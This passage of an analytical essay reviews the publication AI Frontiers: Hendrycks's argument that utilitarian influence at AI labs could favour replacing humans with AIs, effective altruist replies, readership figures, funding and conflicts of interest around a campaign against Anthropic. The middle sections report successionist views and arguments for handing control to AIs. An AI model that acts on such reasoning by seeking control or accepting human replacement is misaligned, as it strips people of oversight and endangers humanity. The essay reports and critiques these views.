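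AI Frontiers returned to the subject in autumn 2026 with Jim Shinn's *A Cold War Blueprint for the AI Age*. Shinn draws on the Cold War strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin to argue that deterrence can be the starting point for cooperation between the United States and China. Hendrycks and Khoja had similarly argued that states will not accept inspections without some pressure.

### Utilitarianism and the replacement of humans

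The third dispute is about what AI developers should value. In September 2026, AI Frontiers published Hendrycks's *Suicidal Compassion*, which argues that total utilitarianism at AI companies endangers humanity. Total utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing across all sentient beings.

The theory is impartial between species, so if AIs can feel pleasure and pain, their wellbeing counts as much as ours. Hendrycks asks what follows if AIs can also get more pleasure than humans from the same resources. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and each produces one unit of wellbeing for humans or two for AIs. An even split produces 150 units of wellbeing, but giving everything to the AIs produces 200. However small the AIs' advantage, the total is highest when humans get nothing.

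Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom described a compromise in which AIs with a great capacity for wellbeing receive 99.99% of resources and humans the rest. In the example above, this would reduce total wellbeing only from 200 to 199.99, so a utilitarian could accept it. Hendrycks replies that nobody can control the future so precisely. He thinks some utilitarians would risk human extinction if they had to choose between guaranteed human survival and a chance of vast AI wellbeing.

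#### The claim of an insider threat

Hendrycks calls utilitarian influence at AI companies a "severe insider threat". He says many people who shape AI models' values have roots in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. He thinks Anthropic has the strongest concentration of utilitarians, but says effective altruists also lead alignment work at OpenAI and DeepMind. He suggests the US government could step in to block their influence once AI can do more of its own development.

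Hendrycks also cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that roughly 10% of people working in AI would accept humanity's extinction because they expect AIs to be morally better than us. Critch estimates that another 5% or so would accept it because they expect AI to be fitter for survival. Hendrycks associates the larger group with utilitarianism and the smaller with accelerationism, which values growth in intelligence for its own sake. Both groups hold forms of successionism, the view that AIs should, or may rightly, replace humans.

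These figures are one researcher's estimates, and they do not measure utilitarianism. Someone could think AIs are morally superior because they would be more honest or more just, without wanting to maximise total wellbeing. Many utilitarians may also want humans to survive. Hendrycks acknowledges that perhaps none of the influential people he names would endorse extinction.

Hendrycks's evidence on handing over control is more specific but mixed. Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher who has worked at Forethought, has argued for giving control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Tom Davidson, a researcher there, has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by a single person, not with democracy.

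#### Eigenism

Hendrycks recommends Eigenism over utilitarianism. Under Eigenism, people weight each being's wellbeing by how closely connected they are to that being. A utilitarian would give everyone the same weight, and an egoist would give everyone else zero. Eigenism lets a parent care most about their own child and still care about strangers. Hendrycks expects people who reason this way to give AIs some moral consideration without letting them replace humanity.

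#### Replies from effective altruists

An effective altruist shared the essay on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in a post called *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*. The poster disagreed with Hendrycks's conclusions but praised the essay as well informed and urged other members to prepare an answer, and several commenters tried to give one.

One wrote that effective altruists worry about human extinction "almost obsessively", and that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AIs might have no wellbeing at all, or might mostly suffer. This is a good reply to the suggestion that utilitarians generally welcome replacement, but uncertainty does not always favour humans. If AIs could get a thousand times as much wellbeing from the same resources, someone who simply maximised expected total wellbeing would favour them even if there were only a 1% chance that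 they feel anything. A more cautious utilitarian could answer that extinction is permanent, so humans should stay in charge at least until they understand AI minds better.

The same commenter objected that Hendrycks treats impartiality as wrong because he and others dislike its conclusions, and added that slave owners would have disliked them too. The essay has a serious gap here because it relies heavily on most people rejecting utilitarianism's extreme implications. But Hendrycks also argues on democratic grounds that even if utilitarianism were true, a small group of employees would have no right to gamble with everyone's survival.

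Another commenter pointed out that an AI with the wrong goals would not maximise anyone's wellbeing, so even a successionist needs to solve the alignment problem before building superintelligence. That gives utilitarians a reason for caution, but it would not reassure Hendrycks, who also fears AIs that successfully act on utilitarian values. Someone else replied that an AI might pursue its own wellbeing very effectively and still wipe out humans.

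Eigenism also drew criticism. One commenter asked whether the theory justifies sexism, racism and nationalism, since it lets people favour those they are connected to. Hendrycks denies that it supports racism. But according to the commenter, a table in the paper on Eigenism gives a family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. The theory may also protect humans less reliably than Hendrycks hopes, because a person who talks to an AI companion every day could feel closer to it than to most people.

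#### Other views in AI Frontiers

These replies appeared on the EA Forum, but AI Frontiers soon published more criticism of the movement. In November, Williams argued that effective altruism was too closely tied to AI companies and too willing to let AI take over the future, and called for humanists to take the lead. The philosopher Émile Torres, whom Hendrycks quotes as a critic of longtermism, attacked EA elsewhere nine days after *Suicidal Compassion* came out. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) warned that Anthropic's stock market listing would bring the movement billions of dollars.

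The Trump administration was also attacking effective altruists that month, but it accused them of promoting AI "doom", according to Forlini (2026) in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Hendrycks complained of almost the reverse, that some of them might not do enough to prevent human extinction.

AI Frontiers has also published authors who are more open to AIs having moral or legal standing. Jeff Sebo's *A Philosopher's Guide to AI Welfare* discusses consciousness, sentience and agency as three possible grounds for moral standing, and argues that they may not occur together in AIs as they do in animals. This complicates Hendrycks's scenario, because an AI that pursued goals but felt nothing would add nothing to a utilitarian's total, though it might still matter morally for another reason.

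Several US states have moved to deny AIs legal status and reject the possibility that they are conscious. In *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, Heather Alexander argues that lawmakers should keep their options open. Someone who shares Hendrycks's fear of replacement could still agree, since a company can be a legal person without having a claim to the world's resources.

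## Who reads it, cites it and criticises it

CAIS says its AI Safety Newsletter, a fortnightly digest of AI news, has over 23,000 subscribers. That figure does not measure the readership of AI Frontiers, which has its own mailing list. Reletter, a newsletter directory aimed partly at advertisers, shows AI Frontiers' subscriber count only to paying customers.

The audiences of AI Frontiers and the AI Safety Newsletter probably overlap. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lists both on its web page *CAIS Publications*, along with a more technical newsletter on machine learning. All three are free and carry no advertising. CAIS also recommends AI Frontiers to readers of the AI Safety Newsletter, along with three other newsletters, including one from ControlAI, which campaigns to keep AI under human control. These channels mostly reach people who already follow AI safety. Guest authors, such as a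 war reporter or a law professor, may bring in other readers by sharing their essays with people who have never heard of CAIS.

### Likes and comments

In mid-June 2026, Reletter listed the five latest essays in the AI Frontiers newsletter with small unlabelled numbers beside them. The first number is almost certainly the count of likes.

| Essay | Author | Days since publication | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|
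| *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* | Peter W. Singer | 7 | 7 |
| *Opt-In Surveillance Is Approaching* | Steven Veld | 13 | 16 |
| *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* | Calvin Duff | 29 | 29 |
| *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* | Anton Shenk | 36 | 22 |
| *Catalytic Regulation* | Yonathan Arbel | 57 | 8 |

Some essays have a second number, probably comments, which is never higher than four.

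The Center for AI Safety's own *AI Safety Newsletter* gets about twice as many likes as AI Frontiers. The newsletter's 12 issues from 17 June to 24 November 2026 had between 16 and 56 likes, with a median of 31, compared with a median of 16 for the five AI Frontiers essays.

The comparison is rough because most of the CAIS issues had been out for longer, and issues keep gaining likes after publication. The issue of 24 November, for example, rose from 20 likes to 26. But time does not explain the whole gap, since Arbel's essay had only eight likes after eight weeks. A digest of the fortnight's AI news may also appeal to a larger share of its subscribers than an essay on one policy question.

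Like counts don't give a usable estimate of AI Frontiers' readership. The AI Safety Newsletter has roughly one like for every 740 subscribers. At that rate, Singer's seven likes would imply about 5,000 subscribers to AI Frontiers and Duff's 29 would imply more than 21,000, even though both essays went out to much the same mailing list within a month of each other.

Likes show how many people reacted visibly to a post, which may not reflect its influence on what people think or do. A legislator's aide who borrowed Arbel's idea of rewarding companies for safety would probably not like the essay first, while an author's friends might like it without reading it. The newsletter's likes also exclude people who read on the website or listen to the podcast. CAIS's announcement of AI Frontiers had only five likes at one point in 2025, though it went out to readers of the AI Safety Newsletter.

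### Use by other writers

Duff's essay contains better evidence, although it concerns someone else's writing. In January 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of advanced AI. The next day AI Era, an influential account on the Chinese platform WeChat, shared an article about it. Anyone who wants to know whether an AI Frontiers essay has spread can look for similar cases, in which a named outsider introduces a particular text to a new audience.

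Effective altruists discussed on the EA Forum how to answer *Suicidal Compassion*, which criticised their movement. Even the person who shared the essay there rejected its conclusions, so the thread is evidence of attention more than agreement.

Citations also need careful interpretation, because a scholar may cite an essay as evidence, as an example of a common opinion or as a mistake to correct. A government document that adopted an essay's proposal would be stronger evidence of influence than many passing references.

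AI Frontiers has made its essays easy for software to cite correctly. The web page of *Suicidal Compassion*, for example, contains hidden tags for the author, date and "journal title", in a format that Google Scholar uses to index academic papers. The tags could also make an essay look more like a journal article than it is, since AI Frontiers does not describe any peer review.

### Opinions of the publication

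Judging an essay is different from judging the publication. The EA Forum member who shared *Suicidal Compassion* called it well informed, but was not assessing how AI Frontiers chooses or edits its articles. Someone could think the essay badly wrong and still think AI Frontiers was right to publish it. Readers likewise learn little about AI Frontiers from criticism of the theory of deterrence that Hendrycks defended there.

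CAIS recommends AI Frontiers as a whole, but it also funds the publication. Authors such as Helen Toner and Anton Leicht have shown more independent approval by republishing work there that they had already sent to their own readers. They presumably thought it a respectable place to appear, but this is modest praise, since republishing an essay takes almost no effort.

A fair assessment of AI Frontiers would have to consider the accuracy of its essays, the quality of its editing and the range of views it publishes. Its popularity and its authors' reputations are not enough to judge any of these.

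### Donors and company ties

AI Frontiers openly says that it depends on the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which in turn depends on donors. On *CAIS Publications*, CAIS credits "the generous support of our donors" without naming them. American charities can generally keep donors' names out of their public tax filings, so the grant lists that foundations publish are often more informative. The names matter because AI Frontiers covers AI companies and effective altruism, and people with money in either may also give to AI safety groups.

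In addition to his post at xAI, Hendrycks took one as an adviser to Scale AI in November 2024, also for a salary of one dollar. Scale supplies AI developers with training data, and its founder, Alexandr Wang, was one of his co-authors on *Superintelligence Strategy* the following year.

Advisers on nominal salaries can still gain access, information and working relationships, and may be reluctant to risk losing them. The xAI advisory role matters most for essays about Anthropic, because the two companies compete to build the most capable AI models.

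### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, CAIS launched a public campaign against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

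According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, a report for The Next Web, CAIS said in its announcement that Anthropic was presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development in February. CAIS also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The complaint in the statement itself is instead that Anthropic lobbied for "self-serving regulation", a charge that people who want more regulation and people who want less could both endorse.

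The signatories include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed. Hendrycks signed, as did Wesley Holliday, a senior editor at AI Frontiers who appears on the list as a Berkeley philosophy professor, and Anthony Aguirre, who had written for AI Frontiers against the open release of human-level AI.

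CAIS described its role in the statement in two ways. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), it said it had "joined a rare coalition" in signing. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the AI Safety Newsletter (*AISN #86*) that CAIS had led the statement. The second description is more informative and fits the campaign's website, where both contact addresses belong to CAIS. A journalist who relied only on the press release could have mistaken CAIS, the organiser, for one of many supporters.

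Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers and Hiscott is a core contributor. Both are named on all 12 CAIS newsletters from June to November, so some of the same people write CAIS's news digest and work on its forum for debate. Hendrycks also speaks for its campaign.

AI Frontiers published Williams's essay on effective altruism on 19 November, the day after the statement and the day Anthropic went public. The essay's tags included "Anthropic IPO" and "recursive self-improvement", so it shared some of the statement's subject matter. The dates are not evidence of coordination, because Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest stock market launch ever, which gave any critic of the company a reason to publish that week. The essay also came out exactly a week after the previous one, which is consistent with a weekly schedule.

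### Do these ties narrow the forum?

There is a good case that Hendrycks's conflicts of interest affect what AI Frontiers publishes. He has publicly called Anthropic unsafe and advises one of its competitors, and he is editor-in-chief of a publication that covers both. Even if he judged every submission fairly, an Anthropic researcher might expect a cold reception and send an essay elsewhere, and readers would never know. Judging by their titles and summaries, none of the 13 newest essays on 19 November defended Anthropic, while those by Hendrycks and Williams attacked people or movements associated with it. But thirteen essays are too few to prove a bias, and publications of this kind rarely run defences of a single company.

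In its favour, AI Frontiers tells readers that CAIS funds it and that Hendrycks directs CAIS, and outsiders write nearly all of its recent essays. Some of these essays make Hendrycks's position harder to defend. In *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, Berg (2025) argued that growing evidence makes it untenable to dismiss the possibility that the most advanced AIs are conscious. Nine months later, Hendrycks warned that concern for AIs' wellbeing could lead people to accept human extinction. Readers persuaded by Berg would have more reason to take that wellbeing seriously, so an editor who wanted only support for his own views would have had little reason to publish the essay.

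The breadth of the coalition against Anthropic also counts slightly in AI Frontiers' favour. Hendrycks can evidently work with people who disagree with him about almost everything else in AI, a useful skill for an editor. But the coalition's members all agreed about Anthropic, and a forum also has to include people who disagree with them about it.

Disclosure and outside authors address most of the concern about conflicts of interest in essays on subjects such as unemployment insurance or nuclear weapons, where CAIS's campaign has little bearing, but less of it in essays on Anthropic, xAI or effective altruism. Readers cannot learn from a general funding notice that the editor-in-chief is campaigning against a company discussed in the essay or advising its competitor. AI Frontiers has already published a more specific note, on *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, which disclosed Hendrycks's part in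 that essay. A similar note on essays about AI companies could list his advisory posts, mention CAIS's campaign and name the editor who decided to publish.
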